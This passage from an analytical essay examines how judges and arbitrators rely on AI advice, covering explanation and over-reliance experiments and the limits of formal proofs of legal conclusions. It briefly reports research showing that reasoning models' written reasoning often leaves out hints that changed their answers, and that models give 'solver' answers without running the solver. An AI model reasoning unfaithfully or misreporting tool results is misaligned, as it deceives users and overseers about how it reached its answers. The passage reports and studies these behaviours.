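The writing scores have other limitations. Participating judges submitted about 4,000 of their opinions from before and after the training, and the researchers found no significant change in length, readability or number of legal arguments. They also had a GPT model compare earlier and later opinions by the same judge. It rated the later one higher in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group.

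Two Pakistani lawyers checked a sample of these comparisons without knowing which opinion was which. They agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (73.0%). The model's scores are therefore some evidence of what lawyers regard as a good opinion. But a reader who sees only the opinion cannot tell whether it ignores a document in the file or leaves out a controlling case. AI assistance could improve an opinion's structure and prose without correcting a wrong legal answer. A language model may also favour text written by a similar model.

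The chat logs contain better evidence than either measure. Researchers could have lawyers grade a sample of JudgeGPT's legal answers, then check which ones the judges adopted in their rulings. This would show how often judges accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones, though not what each judge thought beforehand. It would also show whether targeted training made judges more discerning, as its designers intended, or only led them to use JudgeGPT more often.

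### When a judge should defer

Rejecting an AI's advice is useful only when the human is more likely to be right on that point. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, at the University of Chicago, have compared GPT models with American judges by giving the models materials from earlier experiments. In *Judge AI* (2025), GPT-4o decided a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case that 31 federal judges had already decided. The experiment varied whether precedent supported the lower court and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions but sympathy did not, whereas sympathy swayed the judges. Prompting the model to act more like a human judge did not change this.

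In a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran tested GPT-5 on a dispute over which state's law governed a car accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the 61 federal judges in the original experiment did so 52% of the time. If those rates held in practice and legal correctness were all that mattered, a judge would do best to accept the model's answer on every such question, and any rejection would be under-reliance.

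People disagree about whether legal correctness is all that matters. A judge who departs from a rule may have misread it, or may think it would be unjust in that case. Both count as mistakes in an experiment that scores only the legal answer. The distinction matters less when the parties have told an arbitrator to apply a particular law, since they chose the standard themselves, and more where the law calls for discretion.

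In the Dane County bail data, however, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that a large language model would have made worse decisions than the judge, as would the risk score. Predicting what an arrested person will do is a different task from applying a stated rule. But a well-known simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, suggested that an algorithm more advanced than those most courts use could cut crime by up to 24.7%, or imprisonment by up to 41.9%, compared with judges' own bail decisions. How much a judge should defer therefore depends on the system and the question.

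Experiments with fixed materials also leave out the advocates. A 2026 Irish study found that stronger advocates sway AI judges. If so, a model that applies a rule perfectly to a neutral summary may do worse when one side has much better counsel. An arbitrator would then have reason to check the model's reasoning most carefully when the arguments were unequal. Good advocacy also sways human judges, and deferring to the AI would still be sensible if advocacy swayed them more than it swayed the AI.

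Public opinion may put little pressure on judges to check AI recommendations carefully, because a cursory review seems to satisfy people as well as a careful one. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. People considered the algorithm alone less fair than the human. Human review removed that gap even when the reviewer gave the recommendation minimal scrutiny, although it only narrowed the gap among Black liberals. The experiments measured perceived fairness, not whether the reviewer caught mistakes.

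In a Northwestern University survey of federal judges, about 60% of the 112 respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and slightly more than a fifth did so weekly or daily. The survey measured use, not reliance. A judge who asks an AI tool for relevant cases every week may still read each case before citing it.

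## What prose explanations do to reliance

In the hypothetical construction dispute, a draft award might reject waiver on the ground that the contract requires a signed document and the project manager sent only an email. An arbitrator who checks the contract may find no such requirement, but if she doesn't check, she may feel surer of the ruling because it comes with a reason.

### Checking and reassurance

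Explanations that help a reader spot bad steps can improve her results by the same amount as explanations that merely reassure her. Suppose an AI system drafts 100 yes-or-no rulings, 80 of them correct, and an arbitrator rules the opposite way whenever she rejects a draft.

| | Right rulings accepted (of 80) | Wrong rulings rejected (of 20) | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons given | 60 | 10 | 70 |
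| Reasons help her spot errors | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Reasons only reassure her | 68 | 7 | 75 |

Only her decisions on the wrong rulings show which effect is at work. She rejects more of them when the reasons are ones she can check, and fewer when the reasons reassure her. The difference becomes important if the system gets worse. If only 50 of 100 rulings were right, and she accepted right rulings and rejected wrong ones at the same rates as before, she would average 62.5 right decisions without reasons, 75 with reasons that helped her spot errors, and 60 with reasons that only reassured her.

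### The finding that explanations persuade

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the early experiments that seemed to show explanations improve decisions had used AI that was much more accurate than the people. Anything that made participants agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores. The 2020 study therefore used tasks on which people and AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Some participants saw its answer and a confidence percentage, and others also saw an explanation, with about 100 people in each group.

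The LSAT explanations were the closest to legal prose. One of the researchers took the explanations for right answers from a test-preparation book and condensed them to a sentence or two each. The book justified only the right answers, so the researcher wrote arguments for the wrong ones in the same style. Wrong advice therefore came with reasons that read much like those for right advice.

Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks compared with showing the confidence percentage alone. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which would be expected if the explanations mainly reassured them. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see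 those mistakes themselves and learned to rely on the AI less.

Bansal and colleagues also tried giving arguments for the two likeliest answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. Participants then agreed less often with the uncertain advice, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting the AI's answer helped only if they then found the right one. In a sample of participants' accounts of how they had used the AI, only 2% of the LSAT group described using the explanations to validate its answers. The researchers think that checking an argument about a hard question may have taken too much effort.

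### The cost account and the maze experiments

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh effort against likely benefit when deciding whether to do a task alone, check the AI's advice or accept it unchecked. In their account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking the advice take much less effort than doing the task. They say earlier experiments found no benefit because reading and assessing the explanation took about as much effort as answering the question.

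They tested this in five experiments with 731 participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was usually right on 80% of the mazes. In some groups, a highlighted line showed its path. When the AI was wrong, the line ran through a wall.

In the first experiment, the highlighted path did not affect over-reliance in small mazes, which people could easily solve by eye. It reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares. Accuracy in those mazes also rose, so participants were not just rejecting more advice of every kind. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also predicted less over-reliance in medium-sized mazes but did not find it.

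In the second experiment, some people got the same path in words ("left, up, right"). Over-reliance was higher with these directions than with the highlighted line in both medium and large mazes, and no lower than with no explanation. People who read the directions had to trace each step through the maze themselves.

In a small follow-up, the line turned blue where it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw it never accepted a wrong exit. In another experiment, people relied on wrong advice less often when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last experiment, people put a higher monetary value on explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to follow.

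These results are compatible with those of Bansal and colleagues. A wrong path through a maze eventually crossed a wall, so anyone who followed it far enough was certain to find an unmistakable error. The argument for a wrong LSAT answer contained no such error, because its author had written it to sound convincing. The maze results are therefore good evidence that people check when checking is easy and conclusive, but they do not establish that written legal arguments can be checked this way.

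### Explanations that let a reader verify the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the reader verify the answer, and that most explanations do not allow this. They compiled results for 29 tasks from published experiments and judged that the explanations allowed verification in five of them. People with AI advice beat both the AI alone and people alone in all five of those tasks, and in three of the other 24. The explanations may not have helped in those three, since people who saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores also beat both. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were published, and a different reader might have classified some of them differently.

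Explanations of the same form can differ in whether they let a reader verify the answer. Fok and Weld compare two that highlight text. In the first, a system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted source, so the reader can confirm the answer at a glance. In the second, a system judges a film review positive and highlights the praise in its opening lines. The reader has to read on to check that judgment, and in their example the review ends by calling the film terrible.

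Even good explanations often let a reader confirm a correct answer but not rule out a wrong one. If the highlighted path through a maze crosses a wall, the reader knows that this path fails, but another path may lead to the same exit. Similarly, a system can reach the right answer for a wrong reason. A reader who finds the flaw may then reject a correct answer, which is under-reliance. Even if she avoids that mistake, she has to solve the problem from scratch. In *ARIHQ*, the arbitrator's authorities did not exist, but real authority supported his conclusion. A reader who noticed only the false citations could have wrongly decided that the clause was invalid.

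Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the exit with the shortest route from the start. They expect that showing only the route to the recommended exit would not help much, because the reader would still have to work out the other two. Showing all three routes would let her compare them. This is a conjecture, but it fits legal interpretation well. If an arbitrator is given a paragraph arguing that the email was a courtesy, she also needs the strongest argument that it was a waiver to judge which reading is better.

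When readers cannot check the AI's answer, Fok and Weld, like Schemmer and colleagues, favour relying on whichever is more likely to be right, the reader or the AI. An explanation that readers cannot verify adds little to this policy, because it does not help them judge when to depart from it.

### Explanations and used-car prices

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested explanations from a recent language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In the experiment, 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable. GPT-5.1 had assessed each listing from the photographs and technical details and written a short explanation. Its advice was right on 75% of the listings, according to three automotive experts.

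| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

The increase in acceptance of right advice was statistically significant (p = 0.007), but the small fall in rejection of wrong advice could easily be due to chance (p = 0.515). A direct test found no sign that the effect of explanations on acceptance depended on whether the advice was right, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest difference in either direction.

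Explanations still improved decisions by about three percentage points, because the AI was right three times out of four. If it had been right only half the time and people had responded the same way, the gain would have been about one point. Participants also made many mistakes by relying on the AI too little. They rejected right advice on about 21% of all listings and wrong advice on about 10%, so the improvement was not simply blind trust. Even the most successful group got 66.9% of its decisions right, while always following the AI would have scored 75%.

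Some participants also saw two other assessments, one based only on the photographs and one only on the technical details. When the two agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% but cut rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. The researchers had chosen listings for which the AI was equally accurate whether its assessments agreed or not, so participants could not use agreement to judge whether the advice was right. An arbitrator might likewise be more inclined to accept a draft award, right or wrong, when its analyses of the contract and the cases reach the same result, although their agreement is weak confirmation if one model wrote both.

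### Planted errors and a confident tone

Many current systems also display a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. Readers can inspect each step, which might make this reasoning easier to check than a short justification. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people find errors in it. Each of 800 participants saw one image with a short description of a social situation, a model's reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and planted an error in the rest by removing a necessary step, introducing a contradiction or adding an invented detail. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

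Participants reported an error in 69.0% of cases with a contradiction and 66.3% with an invented detail, but only 39.4% with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of cases where the researchers had planted none. In a separate analysis of reasoning from six AI models, missing steps were the most common fault, occurring in roughly 56–68% of samples. When Park and colleagues asked the models to check the same reasoning, they too detected missing steps less well than the other errors. For an arbitrator, the most likely flaw in a system's reasoning about waiver may therefore be something it leaves out, such as whether the employer ever relied on the deadline.

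Park and colleagues also varied the tone by adding words such as "definitely" or "possibly". People reported errors in 50.4% of cases when the tone was tentative, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Tone did not significantly affect their agreement with the verdict or their trust in the system. These averages include reasoning without planted errors, so part of the drop in reported errors may reflect fewer false alarms rather than more missed errors.

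The results are more revealing when broken down by verdict. Park and colleagues counted a verdict as right if it matched the label in the collection they took the situations from.

| Reasoning | Reported an error, right verdict | Reported an error, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

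People reported many more errors when the verdict was wrong, even when the reasoning had no planted error. The gap in error reports between flawed and intact reasoning was about the same for right and wrong verdicts (51 and 55 percentage points for contradictions, 27 and 21 for missing steps). Disagreeing with the verdict seems to have made people more willing to report an error without making them much better at finding one.

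The breakdown also weakens the conclusion that flawed reasoning persuades people. When the reasoning was missing a step, average agreement on a seven-point scale was 5.15 for right verdicts and 2.81 for wrong ones. Participants mostly rejected verdicts that conflicted with their moral sense, whatever the reasoning. Accepting a right verdict despite flawed reasoning is careless but not over-reliance. An arbitrator deciding a technical point about notice, however, may have no comparable intuition about whether the conclusion is wrong.

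The experiment has two further limits. Every participant saw some reasoning, so the results cannot show whether people accept more advice when it includes reasoning than when it gives only a verdict. The researchers also asked participants directly about errors, which probably made them check more carefully than they otherwise would have.

### Willingness to act on legal advice

Readers of legal advice often cannot judge whether it states the law correctly. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues (2025) asked lay people in the UK about answers to 18 questions on traffic, planning and property law. British lawyers had written one answer to each question and OpenAI's GPT-4o another. On a scale from 1 to 9, participants rated how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

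| Group | AI advice | Lawyer's advice |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First experiment, source named (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second experiment, source hidden (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People preferred the AI's advice by a small but statistically significant margin when they did not know the source. The difference was not significant when they knew it. In a third experiment, 110 other participants tried to tell which answers came from a lawyer, and they did slightly better than chance. Given one answer from each source, a typical participant would have rated the lawyer's answer as more likely to come from a lawyer about 59% of the time.

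The ratings measure people's willingness to act on advice, not whether they can tell good advice from bad. In one question, a homeowner wrote that the council had refused permission for a coloured metal fence and insisted on plain timber. GPT-4o advised complying with the council to avoid fines. The lawyer replied that a fence within the legal height limits generally needs no permission, and that restrictions on colour or material apply only in special cases, such as conservation areas. A homeowner who followed the AI's advice could have given up a lawful fence. Both answers cite legislation and sound reasonable, so she would have to look up the rules to know which to believe.

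Legal expertise does not necessarily reverse this preference, since law professors in another 2026 study preferred AI answers to those of their peers. Professors can judge much of the law in an answer themselves, so their preference is better evidence of quality than a lay reader's. A lawyer who dismissed such answers because AI wrote them could be under-relying on good advice. But preferring the AI's answers overall would not show that the professors had noticed the mistakes in particular ones.

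### Whether the written reasons produced the answer

An explanation can be easy to follow and correct in every step without describing how the system reached its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer, and plausible if people find it coherent. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation can hide a system's weaknesses and give users unjustified confidence in it.

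In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, and looked at cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39% of the time. In the other cases, the written reasoning left out a hint that had changed the answer. Both models date from early 2025, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

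Lawyers have long suspected that judges also rationalize their decisions. In 1929 the American judge Joseph Hutcheson wrote that judges decide by a "hunch" and supply the reasoning afterwards in the opinion. The war-crimes experiment that Posner and Saran repeated with GPT-4o gives his view some support, because sympathy for the defendant swayed the federal judges even though it was legally irrelevant. It would therefore be unfair to reject an AI's reasons merely because they may be rationalizations while accepting a judge's opinion at face value.

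Fok and Weld point out that people, too, often reach an answer quickly by intuition and justify it afterwards. They argue that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether the reader can verify the answer. If the contract contains a 28-day limit, for example, it makes no difference whether the system relied on that clause or cited it only afterwards.

According to the Quebec judgment, people who decide cases sometimes find that they cannot justify their first impression when they try to write reasons for it. A conscientious judge's written opinion is therefore some evidence that her conclusion is defensible. An argument from a language model is much weaker evidence, because the model can argue fluently for either side in seconds. The researcher who wrote the LSAT explanations likewise found an argument for every wrong answer.

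Faithfulness also matters more when the law leaves room for choice. Suppose both readings of the project manager's email are defensible and the system tends to favour whichever party files the longer submission. Its reasons for rejecting waiver could still be sound at every step, so an arbitrator who checked them would find nothing wrong. She would learn about the bias only by comparing many drafts or by rerunning the same dispute with the submissions shortened or lengthened.

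### Quoted clauses and trends in the case law

The cost account suggests looking at a draft award claim by claim, because some claims take much less time to check than others. The times in this table are illustrative.

| Claim in the draft | How the arbitrator can check it | Time | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contract bars claims without notice within 28 days (clause quoted) | Compare the quotation with the contract | 2 minutes | Whether another clause changes its effect |
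| A named case enforced a similar clause | Find and read the case | 30 minutes | Whether later cases disagree |
| The email did not waive the deadline | Read the correspondence and both sides' arguments | 1 hour | Whether another reading is better |
| Courts increasingly enforce such clauses strictly | Repeat the search and read the cases on both sides | 1 day | Whether the search missed relevant cases |

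The quoted clause resembles the highlighted path in the large maze. The system has searched a long document, and the arbitrator needs to check only one place in it. She will know at once if the quotation is false. But an accurate quotation shows only that the clause exists, not that the claim fails, because the system may have left out another clause that extends the deadline. People rarely detected missing steps in the experiment by Park and colleagues, which suggests that she is less likely to notice an omission than a false quotation.

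A claim about the trend of the case law is harder to check. The draft might cite five recent decisions that enforced notice clauses. The arbitrator could read all five and confirm that they exist and that the system described them correctly, but she still wouldn't know whether they were five out of six or five out of fifty. To find out, she would have to do the research herself, so checking takes as much work as doing the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues would expect many people to accept the claim unchecked here, and another paragraph of explanation would only give them more to read.

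The waiver ruling is difficult for another reason. Fok and Weld draw on research which found that a group member with the right answer can convince the others only under certain conditions. For example, the group must share rules for what counts as a solution and have enough information to apply them, and the other members must be able to recognize a right answer. Two lawyers can easily meet these conditions for the wording of a clause. For the trend, they lack the information until someone has found the other cases. For the email, they may have every document and still disagree about what would show that one reading is correct.

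A system could make the trend easier to assess by listing its search terms and every decision it found on both sides, with the decisive passage from each. The arbitrator could then check a few at random and see whether the contrary decisions were older or less relevant. She still could not see cases the search had missed. She would also have to open the list, and a written explanation can make that less likely. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), a fact-checking experiment with 208 participants, found that people used the underlying evidence less often when they had a written explanation.

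## What a formal proof of a legal conclusion guarantees

The reader of a prose explanation has to judge whether each reason supports the next and whether a step is missing. A computer program can check both in a formal proof, far more reliably than a person could, but it cannot check whether the formalization is right.

### The British Nationality Act as a program

Layman Allen argued in 1957 for using symbolic logic to draft and interpret legal documents. Current work on formalization largely goes back to *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986). The Act defines who is a British citizen, and Sergot and colleagues translated much of it into Prolog, a programming language in which programs consist of facts and if-then rules. In their first version, anyone born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force was a citizen if, on the date of birth,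 at least one parent held British citizenship or was settled in the country. Prolog works backwards from a question about a particular person to the conditions for an answer, and the system prompts the user for any missing facts.

The team had to revise this rule as they worked through the Act. One section applies only to people who are not already citizens under an earlier section, so the program had to record how each person became a citizen. Another lets parents make a child legitimate by marrying after the birth, so the program had to record when someone counted as a parent. The team also chose to treat abandoned newborns as citizens from the day they were found, because nobody would know their exact date of birth, although the Act's wording points to that date.

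Sergot and colleagues left vague terms undefined, so the program could answer only that Peter is a citizen "if he is of good character". COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, objects in *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* that the answer then depends on the user's reading of a term that only courts and tribunals can settle. The program also left out case law and treated whatever it could not prove as false. Treating unproved facts as false is often sensible, but a similar program for contracts would assume that nobody had extended a deadline if nobody had entered the extension.

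### Four steps from a clause to an answer

Newer systems use language models for most of the work that the 1986 team did by hand.

| Step | Who or what does it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the legal text into logical rules | A language model, or lawyers and programmers | It leaves out an exception or writes "and" for "or" |
| Turn the evidence into statements of fact | A language model or a person | It records the wrong date |
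| Test whether the conclusion follows | A solver or a proof checker | It runs out of time or receives a program that does not run |
| Turn the result back into words | A language model or a fixed template | It describes "not proved" as "false" |

A solver decides whether a set of statements can all be true together. To test a conclusion, the system gives the solver the premises and the negation of the conclusion. If these cannot all be true together, the conclusion follows from the premises.

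A proof checker such as Lean receives a finished derivation and checks every step. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026), which applies Lean to patents, explains that Lean treats a proof as a program and the proposition as a specification of what the program must produce. If the program meets the specification, the proof is valid.

### One deadline and two valid proofs

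A building contract bars any claim unless the owner gives notice of it within 90 days of becoming aware of the loss. On 1 March, a warehouse owner's foreman noted in the site log that the new floor had some cracks. On 10 March, an engineer reported that the floor needed replacing. The owner gave notice on 5 June. The builder argues that she became aware of the loss on 1 March, while she argues that she became aware of it on 10 March.

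| | Builder's proof | Owner's proof |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The clause bars a claim if notice comes more than 90 days after awareness | The clause does not bar a claim if notice comes 90 days or fewer after awareness |
| Further premise | None | Nothing else bars the claim |
| Notice | 5 June | 5 June |
| Awareness | 1 March | 10 March |
| Days in March, April, May and June | 30 + 30 + 31 + 5 = 96 | 21 + 30 + 31 + 5 = 87 |
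| Comparison | 96 is more than 90 | 87 is not more than 90 |
| Conclusion | The clause bars the claim | The claim stands |

Both proofs are valid. The parties disagree about what "aware" means. It could require knowing about the cracks or knowing how serious they were, and the person who has to be aware could be the foreman or the owner herself. They may also disagree about the evidence, for example whether the foreman made the entry on 1 March. The owner's proof needs an extra premise because satisfying one clause does not rule out every other objection to her claim.

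A solver can still narrow the dispute. It can prove that the clause bars the claim if awareness came on or before 6 March but not if it came later. The arbitrator therefore doesn't need to establish the exact date.

This result depends on a convention for counting days. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) uses German law as an example of how to formalize such conventions. When an event starts a period, the count begins the next day, and a deadline that falls on a weekend or public holiday moves to the next working day. If 5 June was a Monday, notice given that day would be in time even if awareness dated from 5 or 6 March. A formalization that left out the weekend rule would get those two dates wrong, and a solver would still confirm its conclusion.

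### What the check covers

*EconCSLib* (2026), a project that uses Lean to check economics research, describes the guarantee as correctness "up to its assumed premises". This is a great help with a mathematical paper, because a person who reads Lean can compare the definitions and theorems with the paper fairly quickly, while the software checks a proof that may run to hundreds of thousands of lines. In the warehouse dispute, the proof is a few lines of arithmetic that nobody contests, and the arbitrator's work is almost entirely to assess the premises.

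The check rules out a miscount, a gap in the derivation and a conclusion stronger than its premises support. It does not guarantee that the rules are complete or match the contract. A system could enter 60 days instead of 90, or overlook a clause that suspends the deadline during negotiations. The check also does not establish that the log is genuine or that "aware" has the meaning the system gave it.

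Contradictory premises are especially dangerous because any conclusion follows from them. If a system recorded both 1 March and 10 March as the only date of awareness, it could prove both that the claim fails and that it stands. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) describes a system that checks whether its generated rules have faulty syntax or are contradictory, empty or far too broad. The mistaken 60-day rule would pass such a check because it is coherent.

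A formal proof might not have prevented the mistake in the Quebec arbitration. The arbitrator could have used the rule he took from invented decisions as a premise and still obtained a valid proof.

### Nine translations of the same law

*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) measured how much formalizations of the same text can differ. Nine language models each translated ten provisions of European Union law into trees of conditions joined by logical operators such as "and" and "or". One of the nine, Claude Opus 4.6, also matched the conditions that meant the same thing across translations, and a solver searched for combinations of facts on which two translations gave opposite answers. Of the 304 pairs of translations with enough matching conditions for a useful comparison, about half disagreed on at least one combination of facts.

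Pairs that shared more of their conditions did not disagree on fewer combinations. A lawyer who finds all the right concepts in a formalization may therefore still miss an error in how they are combined. In one example, a gym's contract capped its liability for injuries. EU law protects consumers against unfair terms that they did not individually negotiate. For this protection to apply, the model Kimi K2.5's version required that the gym had drafted the term in advance and could not prove negotiation. Vernie and Grabmair explain that either condition is enough, so Kimi's version wrongly cleared the term.

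Other disagreements reflected real uncertainty about the law. The EU's AI Act prohibits certain systems that infer race from biometric data, with an exception that mentions law enforcement. In four models' translations, the exception covered any use by the police, while in another four it applied only if the police had acquired the data lawfully. Legal commentators disagree about the exception too. An arbitrator who received a single proof would not learn that the law was contested, but a system that compared several translations could alert her.

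Agreement between translations is weaker evidence, because models can make the same mistake. In the gym example, Kimi and a second model, GLM-5.1, both treated the test about advance drafting as part of a complete definition, although the directive allows the same result in other ways. Comparing only those two translations would not have revealed the error. The models received only the text of each provision, and some would probably have done better with the guidance and case law that a lawyer would consult.

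### What contracts leave unsaid

People who draft contracts rely on readers to fill gaps. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) studied this using passages from real non-disclosure agreements. A system had to decide whether each passage guaranteed a proposed conclusion, ruled it out, or did neither ("neutral").

Wang and colleagues took 400 examples from an existing collection labelled by ordinary legal interpretation, relabelled them by strict logic, and moved 89 of them to neutral. For example, one agreement covered all information "regardless of the way or form" in which a party disclosed it. Most lawyers would infer that this could include spoken information, but a strict derivation needs the further premise that speech is a form of disclosure. Two annotators agreed on 81% of the labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether a conclusion needed such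 a premise. The final test had 610 items, including some examples rewritten to supply the missing premise.

Five language models did the task both by answering directly and by translating the text into logic and then classifying the result themselves. The researchers also ran each translation through the solver Z3.

| Model | Direct answer | Model classifies its own translation | Solver classifies the translation | Unusable solver code |
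|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

The first three columns of figures give accuracy. A system that always answered "neutral" would have scored 48%. Wang and colleagues conclude that formal structure improves performance, but only Claude gained much from it, and DeepSeek and GPT-OSS did slightly better with direct answers. The solver did poorly partly because some of the code failed to run. When DeepSeek's code ran, the solver was right about 59% of the time. The comparison for Claude is uncertain because the paper's breakdown of the solver's errors for that model adds up to only 12%, less than half the error rate implied by the table.

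The solver was more conservative than the models' direct answers. Claude's direct answers treated a neutral conclusion as guaranteed in 20.3% of all examples, while the solver did so in 3.9%. But the solver also missed more conclusions that the contract did guarantee, 5.4% of all examples compared with 2.5%. With DeepSeek's translations, this second error rose from 9.8% to 21.5%. An arbitrator should therefore read "not proved" as a sign that a premise may be missing, because she may reject a sound argument if she reads it as "false".

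Translations can also add premises that the original text doesn't contain, and a solver still draws valid conclusions from them. One passage required a party to return materials on request, and the question was whether the party could keep some information afterwards. The formal version included permissions and continuing obligations that appeared nowhere in the passage.

Models sometimes gave formal-looking answers without running the solver. When Wang and colleagues told five models to classify an example by running it, all five sometimes gave an answer that differed from the solver's result. They call this "scope laundering", and its rate ranged from 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, though Qwen's figure falls to 28.6% when invalid code is excluded. An arbitral institution that wants the guarantee of a proof therefore has to take the result directly from the solver, not from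 a model's account of it.

Newer models will probably write fewer broken programs, but they cannot remove the ambiguity that trained annotators disagreed about. Wang and colleagues suggest using the solver to find the smallest set of added assumptions that would settle a neutral case, then asking a lawyer whether to accept them. In the warehouse dispute, a system that didn't know when the owner became aware could ask the arbitrator whether it was by 6 March. Wang and colleagues also warn that users may treat formal output as infallible, which is a separate question from how well people can read it.

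### L4L and Chinese criminal cases

*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes L4L, a system that carries out all four steps on Chinese criminal cases. A language model translates the criminal code and official interpretations into rules, which the developers test against decided cases. Two more models, prompted to act as prosecutor and defence lawyer, extract the facts. The solver checks which provisions fit the facts, and a "judge" model writes the verdict and proposes a sentence.

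| Test on one collection of cases | GPT-5.2 alone | L4L using GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed offence provisions that were right | 70.7% | 81.0% |
| Right offence provisions that it found | 81.1% | 77.1% |
| Average error in the sentence | 8.8 months | 8.3 months |

L4L proposed fewer wrong provisions but missed more of the right ones, another sign of conservatism. Chen and colleagues defend this trade-off by arguing that applying the wrong law is worse than overlooking a marginal provision, but either mistake can cause a party to lose in arbitration.

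The improvement in sentencing was small. Chen and colleagues argue that formal reasoning is essential because the average error rose to 20.9 months when they removed the solver. But GPT-5.2 alone had an error of only 8.8 months, so removing the solver seems to have disrupted the rest of the system. Comparing the full system with GPT-5.2 alone better shows what the design adds.

L4L also uses a weaker test than a proof that a provision must apply. It keeps a provision if the solver finds it consistent with the recorded facts. If the date of awareness is missing in the warehouse dispute, "the clause bars the claim" and "the clause does not bar the claim" would both pass. The test is as strong as a proof only if the system has recorded every relevant fact.

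In the paper's worked example, a defendant hands over 10 grams of MDMA, but the prosecution and defence models both record 6 grams. The error makes no difference here, because the next sentencing band starts above 20 grams. If he had handed over 22 grams and both models had recorded 18, the solver would have put him in too low a band. The mismatch may be only a slip in the write-up, but if two opposing models misread a document in the same way, the solver has no conflict to detect.

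The final text can also depart from the solver's result. The judge model followed that result in about 95% of cases in one collection and 97% in another, and a reader who saw only the judgment would not know which cases were the exceptions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that L4L covers only statutes and cannot fully handle case law, open-ended standards or deliberately vague provisions.

### Which arbitral questions suit a proof

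The best evidence for formal treatment comes from calculation. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models on American tax cases. Experts had already written the tax rules in Prolog, so the models had to translate only the facts and the question. All twelve calculated the tax due more accurately with Prolog than without it. GPT-5.2, for example, improved from 73% to 88%. But on questions about whether a statement followed from the law and the facts, all twelve did better without Prolog.

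Some models had probably seen the test during training, so the researchers also changed the numbers in the rules and cases. GPT-5's accuracy on yes-or-no questions that involved calculation fell from 98% to 73% when it worked alone but stayed at 95% with Prolog. This supports using a program for calculations such as interest. But the experiment did not involve translating the law, and GPT-5.2 with Prolog still got about one tax calculation in eight wrong.

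In arbitration, one issue often combines a part that suits a program with a part that does not.

| Issue | What a program can settle | What the arbitrator has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Whether 5 June is within 90 days of a given date | When the owner became aware, and whether the builder waived the deadline |
| Interest | 6% simple interest on $500,000 for 219 days is $18,000 | Which rate applies and when interest starts |
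| Costs | 60% of $200,000 is $120,000, if the contract ties costs to success | Whether the costs were reasonable |
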